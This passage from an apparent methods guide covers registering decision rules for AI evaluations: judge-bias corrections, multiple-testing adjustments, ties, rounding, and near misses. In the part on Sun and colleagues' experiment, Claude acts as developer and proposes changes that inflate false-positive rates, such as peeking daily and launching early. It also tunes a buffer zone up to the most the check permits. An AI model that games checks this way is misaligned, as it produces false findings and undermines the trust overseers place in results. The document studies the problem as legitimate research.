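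Cochran's decision to have the second judge score all 13 questions changed the results but not the verdicts. The planned subset contained one of the four questions that combine papers and one of the three single-fact questions. Averaging only those would have given leads of 1.75 on organisation and 2.33 on grounding, instead of 1.625 and 0.667. The retrieval system's lead on grounding would have looked much more secure because the subset left out the climate question, on which the judges disagreed most.

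The order of averaging would also have mattered. The registered rule is to average the two judges' scores on each question first, which gives the 1.75. Averaging the primary judge's mean over four questions with the second judge's result on its one question would have given 1.0. The two methods agree only when both judges score every question.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A researcher can use human grades on a sample of questions to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge gives system A a lead of 0.80 points over 1,000 questions. On a separate sample of 100 questions, the judge gives A a lead of 0.90, while human graders give it 0.50. The estimated bias is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so the corrected lead is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If the threshold is 0.50, A passes on the primary reading and fails on the adjusted one.

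The correction also adds uncertainty, because the bias is an estimate. If the standard error is 0.03 for the judge's lead and 0.10 for the bias, the corrected lead has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.10²), or 0.104. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.60, so the result would be inconclusive under an interval rule. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 human-graded questions, and adding questions that only the judge scores would hardly reduce it. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it scores, corrections of this kind cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

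*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a way to jointly estimate an LLM judge's errors and the quality of the systems it grades. The method models each score as a weighted sum of factors, such as which system wrote the answer and whether a person or an LLM graded it. It is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each weight.

A statistical model for comparing two systems needs a term for how each grader treats each system. If a grader scores everything 2 points too high, the comparison is unaffected because the 2 points cancel when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. But a grader that favours its own model family, which UK AISI names as a known bias, distorts the difference between the scores. Cochran's data contain both kinds of error. The second judge's grounding scores averaged 2.27 points above the primary judge's,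 and even after that constant difference was removed, the two judges' estimates of one system's lead over the other were only weakly correlated (0.32).

Sometimes a correction should not be used. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Judges can also contradict themselves when the wording is identical, so the paper subtracted each judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings. A judge with 96% self-agreement and 90% agreement across wordings loses 6 points to wording. A judge with 80% and 78% loses only 2 points and looks more stable, although both of its agreement rates are lower. *JudgeSense* therefore reports the corrected figure but draws no conclusion from it when a judge's self-agreement is below 90%.

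### Controlling for answer length

UK AISI also lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of LLM judges. Using human grades does not necessarily remove this bias. In the human votes Bellibatlu and colleagues used for one task, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons.

A researcher can control for length in the design, by requiring answers of equal length, or in the analysis, by estimating how much the judge's scores rise with each extra word. In the wiki study, the wiki's answers averaged 355 words more than the retrieval system's. If a judge added 0.3 points (an invented figure) for every 100 extra words, length would explain about 1.1 points of the wiki's lead. Cochran's data could not supply a reliable figure because the wiki's answers were nearly twice as long on average, which makes the effect of length hard to separate statistically from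 the effect of the system.

A judge that rewards padding is biased, but a longer answer may deserve a higher score for connection if the extra words link more papers. Subtracting the whole effect of length would then remove some of the quality the researcher wants to measure. Balancing lengths can also make some items harder than others, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found in an earlier version of their benchmark. For a registered comparison, the simplest solution is probably to give both systems the same word limit, so that no correction is needed.

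### Correcting for many tests

A researcher who runs three independent tests at the 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one false finding if none of the effects exist. Holm's procedure keeps that chance at or below 5%. For p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040, it works as follows:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 3, or 0.0167. Since 0.010 is lower, the first finding is significant.
2. Compare the next p-value with 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025. Since 0.030 is higher, the second finding is not significant.
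3. Stop at the first failure. The third finding also fails, although 0.040 is below 0.05.

Researchers often report the results of the same procedure as adjusted p-values. They multiply the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raise any result that is lower than the one before it to match. Here the adjusted values are 0.030, 0.060 and 0.060, and only the first is below 0.05.

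The procedure works because of the order of the tests. Suppose k of the effects do not exist. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k tests remain, so the limit is at most 0.05 ÷ k. The chance that any of these k effects has a p-value below 0.05 ÷ k is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are related.

The verdict can depend on which tests a researcher groups together. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether LLM judges detect that an answer cites an outdated document. They used internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which standard replaced which. They gave the judges the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, and in some runs also a line from a record of replacements. They had deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force".

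| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the faulty record, Claude lost eight catches and gained none. Adding a warning that the record was incomplete then produced eight new catches and no losses. The evidence for each change is equally strong, with an exact-test p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. After Holm's correction, however, only the first change is significant (p = 0.008, compared with 0.062 for the second).

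The reason is the size of the group. Shah and colleagues grouped the first test with those for the other three judges. Claude's p-value was the largest of the four, so its multiplier was 1. They put the second test in a group of 12, covering four judges and three ways of presenting the record. Four of the other p-values were smaller than Claude's, so its multiplier was 8. If they had corrected the four tests of the warning as a separate group, the multiplier would have been 2 and the adjusted p-value 0.016. Both groupings are defensible, so a registration should list the tests in each group. Shah and colleagues had fixed their groups before the runs, and they call Claude's result inconclusive.

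### Changing what counts

Judges in this study could object to an answer for several reasons, but Shah and colleagues counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge said that the standard had been replaced. This definition made little difference for outdated citations when the judges had both texts, but a large difference for correct answers. Claude objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, and Gemini to 22, but neither said the standard was out of date. If any objection had counted as a false alarm, their false alarm rates would have been 40% and 46% instead of zero.

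A change of definition can also undermine a result that looked strong. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested whether language models give out-of-date figures from Norwegian law. Each question asks for the value of one figure, such as an age limit, a tax percentage or an amount in kroner, on a stated date. Using the dated history of every figure, Nicolaysen classed each answer as correct, outdated (equal to an earlier value), wrong or uninterpretable. The main analysis used 880 questions.

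There were three hypotheses:

- Models give outdated answers more often for figures that changed after the end of their training data.
- When a model gives an outdated answer, it is usually the most recent earlier value.
- Models answer correctly less often when the question is in Nynorsk, the less common of Norwegian's two written standards, than when it is in Bokmål.

A first run, for which Nicolaysen published the list of models late, could not properly test the first hypothesis. The only model with enough questions on both sides of its training cutoff gave no outdated answers to the questions used in that test. Nicolaysen then registered a second run with a rule that has three verdicts:

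1. If the test rejects the assumption of no effect, the hypothesis is "supported".
2. If it does not, and the 95% interval reaches the smallest effect of interest, the result is "inconclusive".
3. If it does not, and the interval excludes that effect, the verdict is "no effect of interest".

For the first hypothesis, the smallest effect of interest was 10 percentage points. The main test pooled five models and used only interpretable answers, 115 about figures that changed after the cutoff and 1,877 about earlier ones. Outdated answers were 17.8 points more common after the cutoff (interval 7.7 to 28.9, p = 0.0001), and the verdict was "supported".

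Nicolaysen had noticed a problem with this measure before the second run. The figures that changed after the cutoff had more earlier values, about eight to ten on average, against six for the rest. A guess is more likely to match one of nine old values than one of six, and each match counts as outdated. Nicolaysen therefore registered a sensitivity analysis that counted an answer as outdated only if it equalled the most recent value that differs from the correct one, so that every question had exactly one outdated value. In this analysis, the difference fell to 3.9 points (interval −3.6 to 12.7) and the verdict was "inconclusive".

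| Reading | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 17.8 | 7.7 to 28.9 | Supported |
| Developers' "reliable knowledge" dates as the cutoff, where given | 14.0 | 5.0 to 24.0 | Supported |
| Repeat runs, Gemma models only | 10.7 | 3.5 to 19.5 | Supported |
| Earlier figures limited to the 24 months before the cutoff | 8.5 | −0.7 to 18.4 | Supported |
| Uninterpretable answers included in the totals | 5.2 | 0.7 to 10.0 | Supported |
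| Only the most recent differing value counts as outdated | 3.9 | −3.6 to 12.7 | Inconclusive |

The official verdict is still "supported", because the registration made the primary test decisive. But Nicolaysen does not regard the support as robust, since only the last analysis gives both groups the same number of outdated values. That judgement is right, even though every other sensitivity analysis agreed with the primary reading. Those analyses all share the primary test's imbalance in outdated values, so their agreement cannot show whether it affected the result. Some are also barely separate checks, since the second and third runs of the Gemma models classified all 880 questions the same way as the first, and an analysis meant to leave out newly discovered errors gave exactly the primary result.

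The fifth row of the table also shows that the rule can return "supported" for a difference smaller than the smallest effect of interest, which is 10 points. Only 115 of 256 answers were interpretable after the cutoff, compared with 1,877 of 2,579 before it, so including the uninterpretable answers shrinks the difference to about half that threshold. The result still counts as "supported" because the rule requires only that the test find a difference from zero, and it uses the 10-point threshold only when the test doesn't find one.

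The stricter definition also has weaknesses. It misses a model that is two changes behind, such as one that gives the 2024 value for a question about 2026 when the figure changed in both 2025 and 2026. Pooled over all models, only 56% of outdated answers equalled the most recent differing value. If that share had been the same before and after the cutoff, the stricter count would have reduced the 17.8-point difference to about 10 points even if the original measure had no flaw. The difference actually fell to 3.9 points, so guessing remains a plausible explanation for part of the original difference, though this analysis may understate the true effect. The interval includes both zero and 10 points, so the data do not establish whether guessing contributed.

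The results for the other two hypotheses were unclear. Nicolaysen had registered the second as an estimate with no test. The most recent differing value made up 56.1% of outdated answers, with an interval from 46.6% to 65.0%, so it may or may not account for most of them. For the third hypothesis, models were correct 0.4 points less often in Nynorsk, with an interval from −1.1 to 0.3. The verdict was "inconclusive" because the interval included both zero and a drop larger than 1 point, the smallest effect of interest.

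Two individual models received a verdict of "supported" on the third hypothesis, but 93% of one model's answers and 68% of the other's were uninterpretable. After seeing this, Nicolaysen added a rule against interpreting any model with more than half of its answers uninterpretable. Nicolaysen disclosed the rule, and it excluded two positive findings, so it seems unlikely that it was added to favor the hypothesis. Including the rule in the registration would have been even better, since the first run had already shown that both models gave mostly uninterpretable answers.

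### Two rules and two graders for one result

Some researchers fix two decision rules in advance and report both. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied whether language models decline to answer when they should. The prompt states that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing and declining earns t points, where t is the threshold. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only if p is greater than t.

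The 12 models Moon tested hardly responded to the threshold, t. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% when t was 0.75. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have stayed level or risen.

Moon tested whether an effect exists separately from whether it is large enough to matter. For the first question, Moon used Holm-corrected tests. For the second, Moon fixed two thresholds for each measure, an upper one for a "clear yes" and a lower one for a "clear no". Under what Moon calls the point rule, a result is a "clear yes" if the estimate reaches the upper threshold, a "clear no" if the top of the interval is below the lower threshold, and "in between" otherwise. Under the stricter interval rule, a "clear yes" also requires the bottom of the interval to reach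 the upper threshold.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval | Numbers for no and yes | Effect detected | Point rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the threshold when the prompt states p | 0.037 | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0.10, 0.30 | Yes | Clear no | Clear no |
| Consistency with the model's stated confidence | 0.062 | 0.029 to 0.095 | 0.20, 0.50 | Yes | Clear no | Clear no |
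| Correct answers declined needlessly | 0.068 | 0.012 to 0.122 | 0.02, 0.05 | Yes | Clear yes | In between |

The first two rows combine a detected effect with a "clear no", meaning that the effect exists but is too small to matter. The single label "supported" would have hidden that. The third row compares the answers a model declined with those it would have declined based on its own estimate of whether each answer was correct. The two rules disagree here because the point estimate is above 0.05 but the interval extends well below it. Moon treats the result as fragile and does not rely on the more favourable label.

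Moon also repeated the analysis with a second grader, a simple program that counted a reply as declining only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". This changed the verdicts on two of the main hypotheses. On a random sample of 240 replies, the primary grader, an LLM, matched checked human labels 97.1% of the time, and the program matched them 83.8% of the time. The program also missed nearly all refusals by three of the four model families, because those models seldom declined in the first sentence. The disagreement is therefore mostly evidence against the program, though without the human labels a reader would have had no reason to prefer either grader.

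### Registering which reading decides

The simplest registration bases the verdict on one reading and lists the others as checks. Cochran could have dropped the trigger and written: "The verdict uses the average of both judges' scores on every question. We will also report each judge's result separately." The verdicts would have been the same, and Cochran would not have had to define a large disagreement or decide which answers count towards it.

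If a registration includes a trigger, it should state how disagreement is measured, which answers are covered and what happens when a second judge's scores are missing. If it includes several adjustments, it should give their order. It should also say when an adjusted reading is too unreliable to use, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their 90% limit.

A check is not enough when the primary measure has a known flaw. Nicolaysen could have counted the hypothesis as supported only if both the primary test and the stricter count rejected the assumption of no effect. The verdict would then not have been "supported", which matches Nicolaysen's own conclusion. However, this rule would be less likely to support a real effect, especially since the stricter count discards some genuine cases. A less strict version would add a verdict such as "supported on the primary reading only" for when the two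 disagree.

Researchers can also write down in advance how they will interpret each outcome, but they need room to correct that interpretation. Shah and colleagues planned to take one positive result as evidence that judges were not simply reacting to similar titles. They got that result, as the judges flagged far more outdated standards than standards that had only been amended. But every standard the judges wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer one. The team also found that replacements usually repeat much of the old abstract while amendments do not, so the judges may have been reacting to similar text. They kept the registered verdict, weakened the planned interpretation and labelled the comparison of abstracts as unplanned.

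## Results on or near the threshold

Even when a registration specifies which reading decides, the verdict can depend on a tiny margin. Cochran's primary lead on organisation was exactly at the threshold of 2.0, and the adjusted lead was 0.375 points below it. Different wording, different rounding or a new set of questions could have changed either result.

### Exact ties

Ties are common when a study averages a few whole-number scores, as with Cochran's leads, which move in steps of 0.25. If the true lead is exactly 2.0 and the standard error is 0.71, as on Cochran's primary reading, the chance that the average is exactly 2.0 is roughly the area under a normal curve between 1.875 and 2.125, which is 14%. The lead on organisation would pass in 57% of studies under a rule of "at least 2.0", but in only 43% under a rule of "more than 2.0".

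A shortcut gives nearly the same answer when the true lead is on the threshold:

chance of a tie ≈ 0.4 × step ÷ standard error

The step is the gap between one possible average and the next, and 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. With more questions, the step shrinks faster than the standard error, so ties become rarer. If the differences vary as much as Cochran's, the chance of a tie is 8% with 13 questions, 3% with 100 and 0.9% with 1,000.

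A researcher can avoid ties by choosing a threshold that the average cannot equal. With four questions and a threshold of 1.9, an average of 2.00 passes and an average of 1.75 fails under either wording. The adjusted average should not be able to equal the threshold either. If the adjustment averages two judges' scores, the step between possible averages halves to 0.125, and 1.9 still falls between 1.875 and 2.000.

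### Rounding and computer arithmetic

Rounding a result before comparing it with the threshold moves the threshold. If Cochran had rounded to the nearest whole number, the adjusted lead of 1.625 would have become 2 and the verdict would have been "supported".

Drug regulators specify how to round results near a threshold. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. The US regulator, FDA, instructs companies in *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) to round the ends of the interval to two decimal places before comparing them with these limits, as does the European regulator, EMA, in its 2010 guideline. Rounding makes the effective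 lower limit 79.995%.

Regulators have not always agreed on whether to round a result before comparing it with the threshold. On a forum for bioequivalence specialists, zizou (2022), in *New FDA bioavailability guidance*, quotes a draft in which the FDA told companies not to round and a final version in which it told them to. Another post there, *ICH M13A*, points out that the international guideline of that name does not mention rounding, so it is unclear whether 79.995% passes. Software can also apply a different rule from the regulator's. When the European guideline came out, the post *Final version published* noted that an interval from 79.995% to 125.004% would pass under the guideline, but a widely used program would report that equivalence was not shown.

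Rounding to two decimals rarely matters in practice. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, built an AI agent that analyses these drug studies. They ran 300 simulated studies, each under three settings, and rounding changed none of the 900 decisions. In a larger simulation of 936 scenarios, it changed the rate of false equivalence claims by at most 0.03 percentage points. They still say that anyone who deploys the agent with rounding should test the rounded rule, because a test of the unrounded rule does not strictly apply to it.

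Computer arithmetic can change a verdict even if nobody rounds the results. Most programs store decimals in binary, which can't represent many of them exactly. Suppose the threshold is a lead of at least 0.05. Leads of 0.65 − 0.60 and 0.85 − 0.80 both equal 0.05, but in standard double-precision arithmetic the first comes out slightly above 0.05 and passes, while the second comes out slightly below and fails. A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing whole numbers, such as 85 and 80 correct answers out of 100. Cochran's averages over four questions were not affected because binary can represent quarters and eighths exactly.

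Programs also differ in how they round halves. Some round 2.5 up to 3, while others round it to the nearest even number, 2. The simplest rule to register is that the verdict uses the unrounded result and rounding is only for display.

### How often a repeat would change the verdict

A near miss matters less if a repeat of the study would almost certainly miss too. The chance that it would not can be estimated from the observed lead d, the threshold θ and the standard error SE:

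1. If the starting assumption favours no particular value, the true lead is normally distributed around d, with a standard deviation of SE.
2. The repeat's estimate is normally distributed around the true lead, again with a standard deviation of SE.
3. The two variances add up, so the repeat's estimate is normally distributed around d with a standard deviation of √2 × SE.
4. The chance that the repeat falls on the other side of the threshold is therefore

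1 − Φ(|d − θ| ÷ (√2 × SE))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.

| Distance from the threshold (standard errors) | Chance that a repeat falls on the other side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 1.96 | 8% |
| 3.3 | 1% |

The next table applies the formula to Cochran's adjusted leads. The last column uses the wider t distribution instead of the normal curve, because three or four questions give only a rough estimate of the standard error.

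| Lead | Verdict on this lead | Distance from threshold (points) | Distance (standard errors) | Chance of the other side | With the small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, organisation | Below threshold | −0.375 | 0.6 | 34% | 36% |
| Retrieval, grounding | Passed | +0.667 | 0.6 | 33% | 35% |
| Wiki, connection | Passed | +4.625 | 3.6 | 0.5% | 4% |

The lead on organisation missed its threshold and the lead on grounding passed, but the two results are about equally likely to end up on the other side. Only the lead on connection is secure, and even its chance of crossing the threshold rises from 0.5% to 4% after the correction.

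The formula assumes that the repeat uses the same systems and judges with new questions of the same kind, that questions are independent, and that the first result was not singled out for being favourable. If a researcher ran several comparisons and reported the best one, the estimate is probably too high and a repeat is more likely to fail than the formula suggests. A starting assumption that favours small effects also raises the estimated chance that a repeat fails. Cochran's registered model lowers the estimated lead on organisation from 1.625 to 1.500, further from the threshold.

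A judge can also give different scores to the same answers. When Cochran later compared the wiki with the stronger retrieval system, both judges scored the wiki's original answers again. On the four questions that combine papers, the second judge's average score for the wiki's organisation fell by 0.75 points. This lowered the two judges' average by 0.375, exactly the amount by which the adjusted lead had missed its threshold. The rescoring was not a pure repeat, because the second judge now saw the wiki's answers next to a different system's.

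### Different verdicts on similar results

When one study passes and another fails, the difference between their results may be due to chance, so it doesn't necessarily need an explanation in how the studies differed. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) illustrates this with two studies that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is clearly significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

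Cochran's two judges are a similar case. On organisation, the wiki's lead was 2.00 points with the primary judge, which passed, and 1.25 with the second judge, which would have failed. On the four questions, the lead was larger with the primary judge by 2, 1, −1 and 1 points, an average of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.63. The data therefore do not show that the judges would give the wiki different leads on organisation over a larger set of questions.

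By contrast, the wiki's adjusted lead was larger on connection than on organisation by 6.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 5.5 points. These differences average 5.0 points, with a standard error of 0.87, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who claims that two results differ has to test the difference directly, and the registration should include that test if the claim matters.

### A scorer that missed by one claim

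Cochran's automated citation scorer, once corrected to read full passages, came even closer to passing its check. To pass, it had to agree with human annotators on at least 70% of claims and reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.40. Two people independently labelled 100 cited claims, 50 from each system.

| Comparison | Agreement (of 100 claims) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators with each other | 94 | 0.81 |
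| Corrected scorer with the first annotator | 69 | 0.40 |
| Corrected scorer with the second annotator | 65 | 0.33 |

The scorer agreed with the first annotator on 69 of 100 claims, one short of the 70% bar. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 78%. The formula gives a 44% chance that a new sample would reach the bar. Rerunning the scorer on the same claims might also have been enough to reach it, because a plain rerun changed 10% to 14% of its verdicts.

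The rule also left some room for interpretation. Under the plan, the annotators would settle their disagreements to produce a single set of labels, but Cochran skipped this step and compared the scorer with each annotator separately. The scorer agreed with both annotators on 64 claims and with one of them on each of the six they disputed. Its agreement with a joint set of labels would therefore have been at least 64, and would have reached 70 only if the annotators had settled all six disputes in its favour.

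Even if the scorer had passed by agreeing on 70 claims instead of 69, it would not have been a good basis for comparing the two systems. Whenever it disagreed with an annotator about whether a claim was supported, the annotator had accepted the claim and the scorer had not. On the full set of cited claims, the scorer rated the retrieval system about 12 percentage points higher than the wiki. In the sample, one annotator found no difference, accepting 78% of each system's claims, and the other slightly favoured the wiki, accepting 86% of its claims and 78% of the retrieval system's.

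The same labels also produced a p-value just below 0.05. Both annotators found that 8 of the retrieval system's 50 claims had no support in the cited passages. For the wiki, the first annotator found 3 such claims and the second found 5. The test that Cochran had written into the analysis script beforehand gave a p-value of 0.049 for the difference between the systems on the first annotator's labels and 0.28 on the second's. A difference of two claims therefore determined whether the result was significant. A more conventional test gives p-values of 0.11 and 0.37, and Cochran does not claim a difference between the systems.

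### Results that cluster just past the threshold

Published p-values fall just below a significance threshold more often than just above it, whereas the two counts would be about equal if researchers reported every result as it first came out. In *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (2016), Brodeur and colleagues collected about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. They estimated that 10% to 20% of the barely significant results appeared because researchers had chosen analyses that crossed the threshold. Journals' preference for significant findings could not explain the whole pattern.

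Results that narrowly miss a threshold are the easiest to change, because a small change in the analysis can push them across it. One such change is to run a second test when the first one fails. Sun and colleagues simulated this with two equivalence tests that each wrongly declared equivalence about 5% of the time. Using the second test whenever the first failed raised the error rate to 5.87%. In the worst case, where two tests never wrongly declare equivalence on the same data, the rate would double.

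The main experiment put a language model in charge of improving two AI analysts, one for generic-drug studies and one that decides whether an online company should launch a new feature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a change meant to help the analyst detect more real effects. The team repeated this process 20 times for each way of deciding which changes to accept. The target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

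| How changes were accepted | Drug analyst: runs that exceeded 5% | Drug analyst: highest rate | Product analyst: runs that exceeded 5% | Product analyst: highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% |
| Only if they detected more real effects | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% |
| Only if they passed a false-positive check | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% |

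This could happen without Claude intending to cheat, because the easiest way to detect more real effects is to declare effects more often, which also produces more false positives. For example, Claude proposed checking the product data every day and launching the feature as soon as a result was significant. This raised the false-positive rate to 17%, and the proposal failed the check. Claude then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only for very small p-values and used an adjusted threshold on the last day. The final version in that run had a false-positive rate of 4.3%.

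This experiment is about loosening a rule, not moving one result past a threshold. But the pressure is similar, and an AI system can try many more analyses than a person can. If an AI system will do a study's analysis, the registration should therefore specify the exact analysis code as well as the threshold.

### Ways to handle near misses

| Remedy | Effect on a near miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
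| Interval rule | The verdict is "inconclusive" | Firm verdicts need more data |
| Buffer zone | The result gets no automatic verdict | Somebody has to decide, or the question stays open |
| More data under a rule fixed in advance | The study continues | Each analysis needs a stricter test |
| Reporting the distance | Readers can see how fragile the verdict is | The verdict itself stays the same |

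An interval rule would have given different verdicts on Cochran's two leads for the wiki. With the correction for four questions, the 95% interval for the adjusted lead on organisation is −0.5 to 3.7, which is inconclusive. For connection, the interval's lower end is about 2.6, so that lead passes. However, an interval rule requires a larger study to settle a result like the one on organisation. If the true lead there is 1.625 and the scores vary as much as they did here, Cochran would have needed about 97 questions for an 80% chance of an interval entirely below 2.0.

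Near misses still happen under an interval rule, but they occur when an end of the interval, rather than the estimate itself, is close to the threshold. If the lower end only just clears the threshold, an identical repeat has a 50% chance of producing an interval that does not. An advantage of the interval rule is that the verdict then usually changes from "supported" to "inconclusive" rather than to its opposite.

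A buffer zone is a range around the threshold in which the rule gives no firm verdict. Its width should depend on the precision of the study. Suppose a researcher registers a zone from 1.5 to 2.5 and the true lead is exactly 2.0. With Cochran's four questions, the adjusted lead would fall outside the zone about 45% of the time, and the rule would give an unwarranted firm verdict. With 100 questions, this would almost never happen.

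Claude invented a buffer zone around a cutoff in one of the drug-study runs. European rules allow wider equivalence limits when a drug's effect on the same person is observed to vary by more than 30% from one dose to the next. When the true variation is near 30%, chance can push the observed figure over the cutoff and make the test easier to pass. The check rejected Claude's first attempt to use the wider limits because the false-positive rate could have been as high as 6.0%. Claude then proposed sending every study with an observed variation between 25% and 45% to a human. This lowered the upper bound on the false-positive rate to 3.75%, and the check accepted it. Claude later narrowed the zone to between 28% and 40%, which let the analyst decide more studies itself and raised the bound to 4.52%, the highest value the check allowed.

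Collecting more data after a near miss biases the result if researchers do it only when they dislike the first answer. Suppose the true lead is exactly on the threshold, so that a study passes half the time. If a researcher doubles the number of questions whenever the first test fails, then tests the combined data, the chance of passing rises from 50% to 62.5%.

The EMA allows a company that has not shown equivalence in a first group of volunteers to recruit a second group and analyse both together. The protocol has to describe this in advance and use stricter tests. Without an adjustment, two analyses with equal groups could raise the risk of a false claim of equivalence from 5% to about 8%. One acceptable choice is to replace the usual 90% interval with a 94.12% interval at both stages, which leaves 2.94% beyond each end instead of 5%. An AI researcher could do the same by registering 50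 questions, another 50 if the first result is inconclusive, and the wider interval for both analyses.

A company could also repeat the whole study until one version passes. If Cochran's true lead on organisation were 1.625, each new study of the same size would have about a 28% chance of reaching 2.0, and at least one of three would reach it 63% of the time. To guard against this, FDA requires companies to submit all their equivalence studies of the same formulation, including the failed ones, and EMA says that one successful study does not allow a company to ignore the others. Most AI evaluations have no comparable requirement, and they are much cheaper to repeat.

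Sun and colleagues use an error budget to limit the risk from repeated attempts. If a check wrongly accepts a bad version 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten bad versions, so they make the check stricter with each attempt. Attempt number r gets a share of the budget equal to 6 ÷ (π² × r²), which is 61% for the first attempt, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Each attempt uses up its share even if it fails, but the shares never add up to more than 100%, so the total risk stays within the budget however many attempts are made.

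Reporting the distance from the threshold takes almost no effort and works with any rule. Cochran could have written: "The adjusted lead on organisation was 0.375 points below the threshold, or 0.6 standard errors." Readers can then estimate the chance that a repeat would change the verdict. A decision rule is still needed, because without one researchers could describe a small shortfall as a near success and a small margin as a clear success.

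### When a threshold counts as crossed unless ruled out

In a study like Cochran's, a near miss means the researcher cannot claim success. When crossing the threshold would mean that a system is dangerous, it makes sense to treat a near miss as a crossing.

The reason is the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the threshold has been crossed, M the cost of missing a real crossing, and F the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worth taking when the expected cost of a miss is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

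p × M > (1 − p) × F

This can be rearranged to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when p exceeds 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it should act when p exceeds 5%. In Cochran's model, the adjusted lead on organisation had a 28% chance of meeting its threshold. If that threshold had marked a danger, the result would have justified precautions whenever a miss was more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

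Anthropic applied this default to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. Its safety policy sets capability thresholds in advance and requires stronger safeguards for models that cross them. One threshold concerns help with making weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, but could no longer clearly rule this out, the way it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with the stronger safeguards and called the step precautionary and provisional. If the safeguards proved unnecessary, they would have meant extra expense and some inconvenience for users, and Anthropic could later relax them, but releasing a model without safeguards it needed could cause enormous and irreversible harm.

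This threshold describes a capability rather than a single score, so Anthropic had to judge what several tests implied together. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how close the model was to the threshold the way they can for Cochran's leads.

Sun and colleagues apply the same default numerically in their check for false positives, which accepts a change only if the upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. In the drug example, the check rejected 81 of 198 changes. Of these, 62 were truly above the limit and 19 were too close to it to tell, even in the team's more precise simulations. In the product example, it rejected 30 changes, including two with estimated rates of about 4.3%, slightly below the limit.

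This default rejects some good changes, but better measurement reduces the number. When the team ran the drug example with 100,000 simulated studies per scenario, the check rejected 17 valid changes, and the resulting analysts had 74% of the power of a reference method that used nearly the true error rates. With 500,000 simulated studies per scenario, they had 82%, and the check rejected no clearly valid changes.

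The default also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. If a model counts as safe until a test shows otherwise, a small, imprecise test helps the developer, as it does with claims of equivalence. If the model counts as dangerous until a test rules that out, the developer has a reason to run a larger, more precise test. A decision rule for a safety test should therefore state in advance which verdict applies when the interval includes the threshold.

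## Keeping to the registered rule: timing, wording and deviations

A decision rule constrains a researcher only if the researcher wrote it before seeing the results and then followed it. Readers usually cannot confirm either condition from the finished paper, so they need other records.

### Checking that the rule came first

The best evidence of when a plan was written is a dated copy held by someone other than the researcher. The Open Science Framework, AsPredicted and Zenodo, an archive for research files, keep such copies. Some registries also publish a log of every later change. In one record on the AEA RCT Registry (2025), which the American Economic Association runs for randomised trials, the log lists an analysis plan added in December 2025. The researchers had last published the record in January 2024, so a reader who saw only that date would think the plan was almost two years older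 than it is. In another record, the log shows that the researchers updated their entry after 27 minutes with a plan labelled "clean (no track changes, sorry for that)", so the change was probably harmless.

The log also lists a hash for each file. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. A reader can download the plan, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log. A match shows that the plan is the file the researcher hashed, but not when the researcher hashed it. The date has to come from the place where the researcher published the hash.

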